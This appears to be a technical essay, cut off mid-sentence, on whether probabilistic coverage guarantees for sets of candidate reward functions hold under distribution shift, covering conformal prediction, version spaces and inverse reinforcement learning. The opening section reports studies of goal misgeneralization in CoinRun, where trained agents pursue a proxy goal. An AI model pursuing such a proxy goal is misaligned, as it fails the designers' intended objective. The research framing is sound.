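# Whether coverage guarantees for a set of candidate reward functions can survive distribution shift

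## Candidate reward functions, the worst-case rule and the guarantee in question

A coverage guarantee for a set of candidate reward functions is a proved lower bound on the probability that the set contains the reward function an AI system's designers intended. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to take actions that earn a high score. A reward function is the scoring rule, which assigns a number to each situation or to each action in a situation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $R$, written $J(\pi, R)$, is the average total reward the policy earns, usually with later rewards counting for less.

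Designers can seldom write a reward function that matches their wishes in every situation, and several reward functions can fit whatever examples they supply. A cautious system can keep a set of these candidates and choose the policy whose lowest value over the set is highest. This worst-case rule protects the designers only if the set contains the intended reward, $R^*$. Statistical methods can attach probabilities to claims of this kind. Conformal prediction turns any predictor into sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds cap a learned predictor's error at some epsilon, with probability at least 1 minus delta over the training data. Many of these results assume that new cases resemble old ones, and an agent that leaves its training environment can break that assumption in the situations where the candidates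 disagree.

### One game, several rewards

The same data can fit more than one reward, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows with CoinRun, a simple platform video game. Agents start at the left of a level, dodge enemies and obstacles, and earn points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

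In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are achieved at the same moments, so adding any number of levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them. Langosco and colleagues point out that "run towards a tall, left-facing wall" would also explain the agents' behaviour, and they needed further experiments to favour "move right" over it.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line on the way). Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about lines or yellow things, and designers who had only pictured yellow lines might not know which they cared about.

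*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that leads to much the same best behaviour as the true goal in most training situations, but to radically different behaviour in some novel ones. The paper proves that if situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour are rare enough in training, a method that approximately maximizes average reward can end up pursuing the wrong goal.

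Experiments on CoinRun fit this. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a second team, reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level then found coins anywhere in it. Varied training is therefore an effective fix, but someone has to know in advance which features will stop occurring together outside training.

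### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, treats the CoinRun failure as one case of a much broader problem, which he calls model splintering. Most human concepts refer to sets of features that usually occur together. When circumstances change, some of those features can occur without the others, and the old definition no longer settles what the concept applies to. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably followed. Heart surgery made it possible to stop a heart without those consequences, so an automated police officer using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend a concept to such new circumstances while preserving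 as much of its meaning as possible.

Sometimes a concept has only one plausible extension. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of energy, which continues clearly from before relativity to after it. Temperature can be extended in at least two ways, as the physicist's quantity or as the felt difference between a hot day and a cold one.

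He proposes that an AI system first generate the possible extrapolations of its reward, then either choose among them, perhaps by asking a person, or mix them conservatively. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on the game *CoinRun*. After ordinary training, their agent recorded the first 50 time-steps of 50 levels with displaced coins, without any reward information. An algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one matching "reach the right-hand end" and the other "reach the coin".

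The team then tested four agents on 50,000 levels. An agent that always moved right got the coin 55.50% of the time, by running into it. The conventionally trained agent reached 59.13%. A "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two candidates reached 65.42%, and an agent that received one bit of human feedback, a choice between two pictures, reached 71.70%.

The gains are modest, and the last agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it arrived at only those two candidates. It also used unlabelled pictures of the new levels, and Armstrong explained to AXRP why this matters so much. In a picture of one zero above another, a classifier could rely on any curve of either digit, as well as on the top or bottom digit as a whole. Which of these features are worth treating as separate candidates depends on which ones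 the system has seen vary separately. In the CoinRun experiment, the algorithm had already sampled the shifted levels before it produced its candidates.

For the mixing step, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidate rewards, so that gains on one candidate count for less and less while the others stay low. He calls this "more a placeholder than a full method". The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks him about directly opposed candidates, such as one in which a person wants a high bank balance and another in which the same person wants a low one after some arbitrary date. No mixture can serve both, and Armstrong would ignore reversals for which the person's past preferences give no evidence. This is sensible, but it restricts the candidate set by judgment, so any probability attached to the set has to allow for the chance that the judgment is wrong.

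### Why containment matters

Let $S$ be the candidate set, and let $V_S(\pi) = \min_{R \in S} J(\pi, R)$ be the lowest value that a policy gets from any candidate. The case for the worst-case rule takes two lines:

$$R^* \in S \;\Rightarrow\; V_S(\pi) \le J(\pi, R^*) \text{ for every policy } \pi,$$

$$\Pr(R^* \in S) \ge 1-\alpha \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr\big(V_S(\pi) \le J(\pi, R^*) \text{ for every } \pi\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

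When the candidate set contains $R^*$, a policy's worst-case value over the set cannot exceed its value under $R^*$. So with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the value that the designers care about. This bound holds for every policy at once, so it also holds, without further correction, for the policy with the best worst case, which the agent picks after seeing $S$.

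Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, apply this argument to agents that learn from a fixed record of past choices, and they also bound how much reward the caution can lose. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the worst-case rule selects and $\pi^*$ the best policy under $R^*$. If $S$ contains $R^*$, then $J(\hat\pi, R^*) \ge V_S(\hat\pi) \ge V_S(\pi^*)$, so the loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ is at most $J(\pi^*, R^*) - V_S(\pi^*)$, the amount by which the set undervalues the best policy. The loss is zero if $R^*$ is the only member of $S$, but a single candidate that assigns $\pi^*$ far too low a value can make the rule lose almost all the achievable reward. Li and colleagues therefore require both that the set contain $R^*$ and that every member lie within a fixed distance of $R^*$.

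Averaging the candidates, as the prudent CoinRun agent does, gives no such floor. In an invented example, policy A runs straight to the right and is worth 1 under "right-hand end" and 0.55 under "coin". Policy B makes detours and is worth 0.70 and 0.75. A has the higher average (0.775 against 0.725), but B has the higher worst case (0.70 against 0.55). If the designers meant the coin, A is worth 0.55, well below its average.

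If the set does not contain the true reward function, a policy's minimum value over the set gives no lower bound on its true value. For example, if the set contains "right-hand end" and "tall wall" but not "coin", a policy that always runs right can have a perfect worst-case value and touch a coin only by accident. Recent work on robust training tends to assume containment explicitly. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) derives a certified lower bound on worst-case performance that applies when its set of possible preferences captures the real uncertainty.

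*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes as candidates all rewards that have a given correlation with a known proxy reward, measured over the situations that a reference policy visits. Its theorem assumes that the true reward is among these candidates and that the new policy visits only situations the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the correlation constrains nothing, so a candidate can assign arbitrarily bad scores. In CoinRun, rewards for reaching the right-hand end and for reaching the coin correlate perfectly over the training levels, but this doesn't limit how much they differ once the coin moves.

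### When new cases resemble old ones

A coverage guarantee replaces the assumption that the set contains the true reward function with a probability that it does, but usually requires an assumption about the data. The most familiar is that cases are independent draws from a single distribution. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the cases stays the same however they are reordered. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) describes this intuitively as meaning that each case's index doesn't matter.

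Exchangeable cases need not be independent. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes that averaging several distributions with independent draws usually gives one that is exchangeable but not independent. Suppose someone picks one of two level generators by lot and draws every CoinRun level from it. Early levels then give clues about later ones, but every order of the same levels is equally likely. Cases must all have the same distribution to be exchangeable, but that is not enough. If the second of three numbers always copies the first and the third is a fresh draw from the same source, all three have the same distribution, but swapping the last two changes the joint distribution.

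Under exchangeability, the conformal guarantee is $\Pr(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})) \ge 1-\alpha$, where $X_{n+1}$ is the new case, $Y_{n+1}$ its correct answer and $C$ the set that the method returns. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that this holds for finite samples and for any underlying model, however poor. A poor model leads to a large set, possibly an infinite one. A trivial set, which contains every possible answer, is always valid but uninformative.

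A distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the earlier data and the process that produces the new case. Under a covariate shift, different situations turn up, but the correct judgment of each stays the same. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a concept shift, in which the correct answer to the same situation changes. Either can make the ordinary conformal guarantee fail.

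Covariate shift is the easier of the two to repair, because one can give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. But *KMM-CP* (2026) states that this repair requires every situation that can occur in the new setting to have been possible in the old data. The range of situations that the data can contain is called the data support.

If the intended reward was always "reach the coin", moving the coin is a covariate shift, because touching the coin counts as success both before and after the move. The shift also goes outside the support of the training data. Levels with a coin halfway along had probability zero in training, so no reweighting of the old levels can represent them.

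The case of death is harder to classify because the answer depends on how much the description of a situation includes. If a system records only whether the heart has stopped, modern surgery brings a concept shift, because a record that once meant "dead" may no longer mean that. If the system also records the operating theatre, surgery brings a new situation and leaves the old judgments unchanged. Neither label suits the yellow gem if the designers have not yet made up their minds about it, because there is no correct judgment to preserve or change.

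The word "coverage" has two meanings in this literature. Angelopoulos and colleagues use it for the event that a set contains the truth. Li and colleagues use it for data support, so a dataset has insufficient coverage when it leaves out situations or actions. Coverage in the first sense is possible even with very little data on the relevant situations, because a statistician can still build a set that contains the truth 95% of the time, provided the set is large enough.

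### Three ways to fail

A coverage guarantee can fail under distribution shift in three ways, and repairing one failure can cause another.

A check on training levels does not show whether containment stays probable after the shift. A candidate set that holds only "reach the right-hand end" would pass, because it gives the correct score in every training level, but the check does not cover levels where the coin is elsewhere.

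A set that includes every reward function that fits the training levels will contain the coin reward, but it may be too large to be useful. It will also contain functions that give large penalties to anything that never occurred in training, and under the worst-case rule these functions will determine what the agent does.

A set can contain the intended reward only if the system can represent that reward. A system that can represent only positions in a level, for example, will never propose the coin, whatever the data. Armstrong told AXRP that people have pieces of values and preferences, formed in various real and imagined environments, that often contradict each other and have no true essence behind them. If he is right, there may also be no $R^*$ for a set to contain in some novel situations until people have decided what they want there.

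## What conformal prediction guarantees, and why it covers judgments and not reward functions

Conformal prediction attaches a probability to a set of possible answers, and its short proof shows exactly which event has that probability. The event is that the set contains a person's next judgment. The worst-case rule, however, needs a set that contains the reward function behind all of that person's judgments.

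### Building the set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which uses separate data to train a model and to measure its errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a short procedure. Suppose designers rate situations in a game from 0 to 10, and a trained neural network $f$ predicts their ratings.

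1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is large when the rating $y$ fits the situation $x$ badly, judging by the model. A simple choice is the size of the network's error, $|y - f(x)|$.
2. Have the designers rate $n$ fresh situations, the calibration set, and compute the score of each.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate one is willing to accept.
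4. For a new situation $x$, return every rating $y$ with $s(x,y) \le \hat q$.

With 99 calibration situations and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest error, because $0.9 \times (99 + 1) = 90$. If that error is 1.4 points and the network predicts a 6 for the new situation, the set is the interval from 4.6 to 7.4.

The proof that this interval contains the designers' rating at least 90% of the time uses only the ranks of the scores. The new situation's true rating, which nobody has seen yet, also has a score, making 100 with the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 situations are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the same fixed formula produced each one. Barring ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

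The new score is at or below the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when at most 89 of them are lower, which means it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. This has probability 90/100. The interval contains the true rating exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold, so the interval contains the true rating with probability 90/100. The same argument gives the general guarantee of at least $1-\alpha$ coverage and, if there are no ties, an upper bound of $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

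The argument doesn't assume that the network is accurate. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, add that the network's training data may come from a different distribution, since only the calibration cases and the new case have to be exchangeable. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even if the scores are random noise, the method returns a random selection of the possible answers that is large enough to include the right one 90% of the time.

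A calibration set can also be too small. With eight situations and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and the method returns the trivial set. A finite threshold requires at least nine situations for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

### What the probability averages over

The 90% coverage is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Hullman and colleagues report that applied papers sometimes describe it as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty, as if it held for each particular prediction set. They compare this to the common misreading of a 95% confidence interval.

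A method can meet its average coverage guarantee and still cover rare situations poorly. Suppose nine-tenths of situations are routine and the method covers 95% of them, while the remaining tenth are odd and it covers 45% of those. Overall coverage is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90$, which meets a 90% guarantee. A designer could not tell from that figure how well the method covers the odd situations.

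Coverage also depends on which situations are drawn for calibration. Once the designers have rated their 99 situations, the threshold is fixed, and it covers a fixed but unknown share of future situations. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the cases are independent draws from one distribution and there are no ties, this share follows a Beta distribution across calibration samples, here Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 46% of calibration samples therefore produce a threshold whose true coverage is below 90%, though seldom far below.

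Someone who will calibrate once and then deploy for years may want protection against an unlucky sample. A PAC prediction set provides it:

$$\Pr\Big( \Pr\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid \text{calibration data}\big) \ge 1-\alpha \Big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is the coverage that a given calibration sample achieves on new cases. The outer probability is the chance of drawing a sample whose coverage is high enough. The same recipe with a higher threshold gives this guarantee. With 99 calibration scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the Beta distribution sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, so the intervals are wider.

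This protection also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability, which is enough for marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a PAC guarantee relies on the distribution of the calibration scores converging to the true distribution as $n$ grows, which happens with independent draws but may not with merely exchangeable ones. The protection also doesn't extend to every kind of conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data by retraining the model with each possible answer for the new case. For this version, they construct a contrived score under which nearly a fraction $\alpha$ of training samples lead to coverage of zero.

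### One fixed function

Neither guarantee is about $R^*$. Suppose, to make things as easy as possible, that the designers are perfectly consistent, so that their rating of any situation $x$ is exactly $R^*(x)$. It is tempting to collect every reward function that stays inside the intervals,

$$S = \{R : R(x) \in C(x) \text{ for every situation } x\},$$

and to call this a 90% candidate set. But $R^*$ belongs to $S$ only if the network's error stays within the threshold in every situation that can occur, and the conformal guarantee allows larger errors in one situation out of ten.

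The probability that $S$ contains $R^*$ is typically zero. If the network's errors vary continuously, then whichever 99 situations the designers rate, some situations have errors larger than the 90th smallest of those 99. $R^*$ falls outside the band in those situations, so $S$ excludes it. Raising the threshold doesn't help as long as it remains one of the observed errors.

Conformal prediction covers ratings, so it can also miss the intended reward $R^*$ when designers rate the same situation differently. If half the designers rate a situation 0 and the other half rate it 10, the intended reward might reasonably be 5, but the set {0, 10} contains every rating and leaves out 5.

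Conformal prediction still gives a valid answer to someone who wants to know what the designers would say about the next level of a game, provided that the level comes from the same source as the calibration cases. Variants that reweight those cases, or adjust the threshold as new labels arrive, loosen that condition, but they too cover labels rather than reward functions. But an agent that optimizes against a candidate set needs the guarantee to hold in every situation its policy might reach.

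### Covering a list of situations at once

One repair is to guarantee coverage only for a finite list of situations. If the agent will only ever face 50 situations, all from the same source as the calibration situations, each can be given an interval with an error rate of $0.1/50 = 0.002$. The chance that at least one interval misses is then at most the sum of the error rates, 0.1. If the ratings are consistent, the set of reward functions whose values fall inside all 50 intervals contains $R^*$ with probability at least 90%, which is the containment required for the worst-case rule.

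With the corrected error rate of 0.002, the threshold is finite only if $n+1 \ge 500$, so the designers have to rate at least 499 situations, compared with nine for a single 90% interval. With exactly 499, the threshold is the largest error in the calibration set, so a single outlier can set the width of every interval. The correction is still necessary, because without it, 50 separate 90% intervals based on a large calibration set all hold at once with probability close to $0.9^{50}$, or about half of one percent.

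Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for large calibration sets, no choice of threshold does much better than adding up the error rates. Using ranks directly requires slightly fewer calibration errors. If the threshold is the largest calibration error, all 50 intervals hold exactly when the largest of all $n+50$ errors is in the calibration set. This has probability $n/(n+50)$, which reaches 0.9 at $n = 450$.

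In general, a 90% guarantee requires nine rated situations for every situation it covers. In a game with only 500 possible situations, the designers would have to rate 450, picked at random, to get that guarantee for the other 50, so they would save little work compared with rating them all.

The intervals cover only the situations on the list, which is a more serious limit than the cost. A reward function that passes through all 50 intervals can take any value in a situation that isn't listed, so only the bounds on reward limit the worst case for a policy that reaches one. Adding the worrying situations to the list doesn't solve this, because the intervals are valid only for situations that are exchangeable with the ones the designers rated. For example, ratings of ordinary CoinRun levels don't give a valid interval for a level where the coin has moved.

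### Treating people as the cases

The other repair is to treat each person, with their complete reward function, as one case. The guarantee could then cover the next person's complete reward function.

Suppose we know nine people's full reward functions and have chosen a reference function beforehand. We score each person by the largest gap, over all situations, between their function and the reference. We then build a band that extends above and below the reference by the largest of the nine scores. If a tenth person comes from the same population, the band contains their entire reward function with probability at least 90%, with no correction for the number of situations.

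The requirement that the reward functions be "fully known" is a problem because nobody can write down a complete one, and it would have to cover the novel situations where containment matters most. The probability also applies to a random member of a population, so a company that serves many users could use the guarantee, but a single design team whose $R^*$ is not drawn from any population could not.

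Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, work with what people do reveal, which is their decisions. Inverse optimization means inferring what someone was trying to optimize from the choices they made. Their motivating example is a ride-hailing company that suggests routes to drivers. There is a true cost vector $\theta^*$, with one entry per road, but each driver goes by a noisy perception of it, $\hat\theta$, and picks the route that is cheapest under that perception. The company sees the routes and never the cost vectors. (A cost vector is a reward function with the sign reversed.)

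The method first fits a single cost vector $\bar\theta$ to part of the decisions. For each held-out decision, the conformal score is the smallest angle between $\bar\theta$ and any cost vector that would make that decision optimal. The threshold for coverage level $\gamma$ is the $\lceil \gamma(N+1) \rceil$-th smallest of the $N$ held-out scores. The uncertainty set consists of all cost vectors within that angle of $\bar\theta$, and the company suggests the route with the lowest worst-case cost over the set.

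Lin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $\gamma$, the set contains some cost vector under which the next person's decision is optimal. This guarantee covers decisions, so the set need not contain $\theta^*$, or even the costs as that person perceives them. If a driver takes the motorway, for example, the set only has to include one of the cost vectors that make the motorway cheapest. If drivers as a group underestimate tolls, the set can be valid for their decisions but centred on the wrong costs.

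They also give a PAC-style version. With probability at least $1 - 1/N$ over the held-out data, the true coverage is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\log(N+1) + 2\log N}{N}} + \frac{2}{N}$$

of $\gamma$. For $N = 200$, the size of their held-out set in most experiments, this margin is about 0.52, which is too wide to be of any use. It takes around 10,000 decisions to bring it below 0.1.

The theorem on the quality of the suggestions bounds two gaps. The actual optimality gap is how much worse a suggestion is than the best option under $\theta^*$. The perceived gap is the same difference under the decision-maker's own $\hat\theta$. Both bounds get looser as the angle of the set grows and as the cost vectors that explain a single decision get further apart. The bound on the actual gap also depends on the distance between $\theta^*$ and the average perception. The theorem assumes this distance is limited,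 but it can't be determined from the data.

The theorem requires coverage with probability 1. Calibration on a finite sample cannot certify that. Lin and colleagues suggest aiming for close to 100% instead, which does not quite meet the theorem's condition.

One of the paper's examples shows what the worst-case rule adds. A person needs $u$ units of something. One unit of good A supplies 1 and one unit of good B supplies $u$. The two goods have the same true price, so the best plan is to buy a single unit of B. But people's perceived prices vary widely, and a few think A is so cheap that they buy $u$ units of it. The usual method fits one price vector to everyone's decisions and converges on prices at which the two plans cost the same, so the system picks at random among all mixtures of them. For $u = 100$, this costs 35 more on average than the best plan. Guarding against a set of price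 vectors instead leads the system to choose B every time, which costs no more than the best plan.

The larger experiments used 1,000 simulated people on a shortest-path problem with 120 cost parameters and a knapsack problem (choosing items to fit a budget) with 10. Each person perceived every true parameter multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, plus noise. Depending on $\gamma$, the conformal method cut the actual gap by 20.1–30.4% on shortest paths and 40.3–57.0% on the knapsack, compared with fitting a single vector. It cut the perceived gap by 15.0–23.2% on shortest paths and 13.5–20.1% on the knapsack. With only 160 decisions for fitting and calibration together, the method had no advantage.

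These improvements are real, but it's unclear how much of them comes from coverage. Performance rose quickly until $\gamma$ reached about 50%, then stayed flat or got slightly worse. If containment caused the improvements, we would expect 95% sets to beat 50% sets. Perhaps any reasonable amount of hedging helps when a point estimate is fragile. The experiments also don't test distribution shift, because the test decisions came from the same simulated population as the rest.

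### When the worst-case rule is the right response

How an agent should act on a prediction set is a separate question. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent should follow the worst-case rule, which the paper calls max-min.

In their setting, an agent sees a situation $x$, takes an action $a$ and receives utility $u(a,y)$, which depends on an answer $y$ that it cannot see. The agent wants to make a promise $\nu(x)$ about its utility that it keeps with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and it wants the average promise to be as high as possible. In finance this kind of objective is called value at risk. The agent knows nothing about the answer except the set $C(x)$ and the fact that such sets contain the answer with marginal probability at least $1-\alpha$. It therefore prepares for the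 least favourable distribution that is consistent with this fact. For $\alpha$ below one half, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\max_{a}\, \min_{y \in C(x)} u(a,y).$$

Intuitively, an agent has no grounds to promise more than the worst answer in each set allows, because the coverage guarantee doesn't rule out that answer being the true one. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that even an agent that knew the full distribution could do no better than to apply the worst-case rule to a suitably designed set. They give an algorithm that approximates such sets from data, and its promises hold at the stated rate if the cases are exchangeable.

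This theorem is hard to apply to reward uncertainty mainly because it assumes that $u$ is known and only the answer $y$ is unknown. To apply it, one has to treat the reward function $R$ as the unknown answer and let $u(a,y)$ be the value $J(\pi,R)$. The calibration data must then be a sample of reward functions from the same source as the intended one, as in the example of the nine people with fully known preferences.

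The objective matters as well. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep most of the setting but have the agent minimize its expected loss. A promise that may fail with probability $\alpha$ puts no limit on how badly it fails, whereas an average loss counts every failure at its full size. Their theory also assumes coverage in each situation separately, which they acknowledge is an idealization. They show that the worst expected loss of action $a$ is then

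$$L(a) = \ell^{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha\,\big(\ell^{\text{out}}(a) - \ell^{\text{in}}(a)\big)_+,$$

where $\ell^{\text{in}}$ and $\ell^{\text{out}}$ are the worst losses inside and outside the set, and the subscript plus means that a negative difference counts as zero. The worst-case rule minimizes only the first term.

One of their loss tables, for decisions based on chest X-rays, shows the difference. Suppose the set for a patient is {normal} and $\alpha = 0.1$. Taking no action has zero loss if the patient is healthy and a loss of 100 if the patient has pneumonia or COVID-19, so $L = 10$. Ordering more tests has a loss of 6 for a healthy patient and at most 3 otherwise, so $L = 6$. The worst-case rule uses only the losses for labels in the set, so it selects no action. Minimizing $L$ selects more tests, as it would for any $\alpha$ above 0.06.

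Their experiments are consistent with this. With milder losses, the two methods performed similarly. When the loss for serious mistakes was ten times as large, Kiyani and colleagues' method got sharply worse as $\alpha$ grew, while the method that accounts for outcomes outside the set remained stable and almost eliminated the most serious mistakes.

For an agent with candidate reward functions, the functions that calibration has excluded still enter the formula through $\ell^{\text{out}}$, with weight $\alpha$. If some excluded function can assign arbitrarily large penalties to every action, the second term is infinite for all of them and the formula cannot rank them. So an agent that cares about expected loss needs a bound on the loss under the excluded functions, which a coverage guarantee doesn't provide.

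Hullman and colleagues raise a broader doubt about the max-min result. A doctor usually knows things that the model does not, and a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more plausible. They think the best way to combine the doctor's knowledge with the prediction set is still undefined. Kiyani and colleagues' result applies to an agent with no other information, so it may fit an automated system better than a doctor.

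### Certifying outputs

Some methods use conformal ideas for alignment without a candidate set. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) selects, from outputs a model has already produced, the ones people can use without checking. In its main example, a model writes reports on X-ray scans, and a report counts as aligned if it is similar enough to what a human expert wrote.

For a batch of scans with expert reports, one can compute the true alignment score of each machine report. Part of this batch trains a second, simple model to predict alignment, and the rest serves for calibration. Each new report then gets a conformal p-value,

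$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{misaligned calibration reports that the predictor rated at least as high}\}}{n+1}.$$

If 99 calibration reports include only two bad ones that the predictor rated at least as high as the new report, then $p = 0.03$. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to handle many tests at once, picks out the reports with small enough p-values. Selecting 50 of 500 new reports at a target error of 0.1 requires each of the 50 to have a p-value of at most 0.01. The remaining reports go to a human.

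Gui and colleagues prove that if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of misaligned reports among those selected, is at most the target. Because this is an average, the proportion in a particular batch can exceed the target. A procedure that selects nothing satisfies the guarantee automatically.

Selecting outputs this way is more reliable than giving each output a prediction set and then using the promising ones, because coverage can fail after selection. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that follows up only the cases with high predicted values. Many of those predictions may be too high, so a method with 90% coverage overall can have much lower coverage among the selected cases.

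The guarantee is only as meaningful as the test for alignment. In their question-answering experiments, Gui and colleagues counted an answer as aligned if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by the standard ROUGE-L score, was at least 0.3. That may be a fair proxy for whether a trivia answer is correct, but it is a poor measure of what a user wants overall.

Even with a perfect test, certifying outputs would not replace a candidate set. The certificate applies to existing outputs from a fixed model, on prompts like the earlier ones. An agent choosing a policy has to compare untried courses of action, and it needs a value for each under every reward function the designers might have meant.

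## Confidence sets of reward functions that stay valid when situations change

Conformal prediction gives a probability that a prediction set will contain a person's next judgment, so its guarantee depends on how the next situation is drawn. A system can instead use past data to build a set of complete reward functions. Whether that set contains the true reward function $R^*$ depends only on the past data, so a later covariate shift cannot make the claim false.

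With $D$ for the past data and $S(D)$ for the set that a system builds from it, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(R^* \in S(D)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Only $D$ is random here, whereas conformal coverage also averages over the new case. If someone moves the coins next year, this year's data don't change, so $S(D)$ still contains $R^*$ if it did before.

A set of functions $S(D)$ also gives a set of possible values for each situation $x$, one value $R(x)$ for each $R$ in $S(D)$. If $S(D)$ contains $R^*$, these values include $R^*(x)$ in every situation at once, even in situations nobody anticipated when the data were collected. A band of 90% conformal intervals doesn't have this property.

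In exchange, the system needs a class of candidates that includes $R^*$ and a correct model of how $R^*$ generates the data, neither of which conformal prediction requires.

### A thousand candidates and 500 labels

Suppose a system has 1,000 candidate reward functions for CoinRun, each of which marks every possible level ending as a success or a failure. The designers pick 500 endings independently from the training levels and mark them without mistakes. The system then discards every candidate that disagrees with any of the 500 marks. The remaining candidates, which fit all the data so far, are called the version space.

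If $R^*$ is one of the 1,000, it is certain to survive, because the designers' marks are the values of $R^*$. This holds even if an adversary chose all 500 endings.

The marks also limit how wrong the survivors can be, but only on endings like the ones the designers marked. A candidate that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of training endings fits 500 independent ones with probability $(1-\epsilon)^{500}$, which is at most $e^{-500\epsilon}$. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates is at least this wrong and still survives is therefore at most $1000\,e^{-500\epsilon}$. Setting this equal to $\delta = 0.05$ gives

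$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln(1000/0.05)}{500} \approx 0.0198.$$

So with probability at least 95%, every survivor errs on at most about 2% of endings like those in training.

After the coin moves, this 2% no longer applies. The candidate "reach the right-hand end" survived because it made no errors on the training endings, but it is wrong about every ending where the agent stands at the right-hand wall without having touched the coin. The other survivors could all make the same mistake, and we could not tell from the 500 marks.

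This can happen even with a kind of situation that does appear in training. If it makes up 0.2% of training endings, a sample of 500 contains none about 37% of the time ($0.998^{500}$). A candidate that is wrong only on those endings then stays in the set, and it will be wrong half the time if they later become half of all endings.

The version space remains valid under this shift because it still contains $R^*$. For an agent at the wall without the coin, some of its members give "success" and others "failure", so the prediction set is trivial. A conformal set based on the same 500 marks would probably contain only "success" and be wrong every time.

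Real designers make mistakes, so a system that discards candidates after a single disagreement would almost certainly discard $R^*$. With a 5% chance of a mistake on each mark, the probability that $R^*$ fits all 500 is about $7 \times 10^{-12}$. If the system instead keeps every candidate that disagrees with at most 33 of the 500 marks, it keeps $R^*$ with probability at least 95%, provided that mistakes are independent and no more frequent than 5%. This again holds for any choice of endings. However, the remaining candidates can then be wrong on roughly 8% of training-like endings instead of 2%, by a normal approximation.

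### Reward functions that explain an expert

Designers often find it easier to show what they want than to label situations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert, usually a person who does the task well. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, however much of it the learner sees. Alberto Maria Metelli and co-authors proposed in 2021 that the learner recover all of them instead of choosing one.

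Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define this feasible reward set as the set of all reward functions under which the expert's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal:

$$F = \Big\{ R : J_p(\pi_E, R) = \max_{\pi} J_p(\pi, R) \Big\}.$$

The subscript $p$ stands for the environment's dynamics, the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. If the expert acts optimally for $R^*$, the set contains $R^*$ by definition.

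People rarely act optimally, so Lazzati and colleagues also define a looser set. It contains every reward function under which the expert falls short of the best policy by between $L$ and $U$. This set contains $R^*$ if the expert's true shortfall is in that range, so someone has to know suitable values of $L$ and $U$ in advance.

Even perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour rules out surprisingly little. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the set explicitly for tasks that last a fixed number of steps. A reward function belongs to it if, for each step $h$, state $s$ and action $a$, one can write

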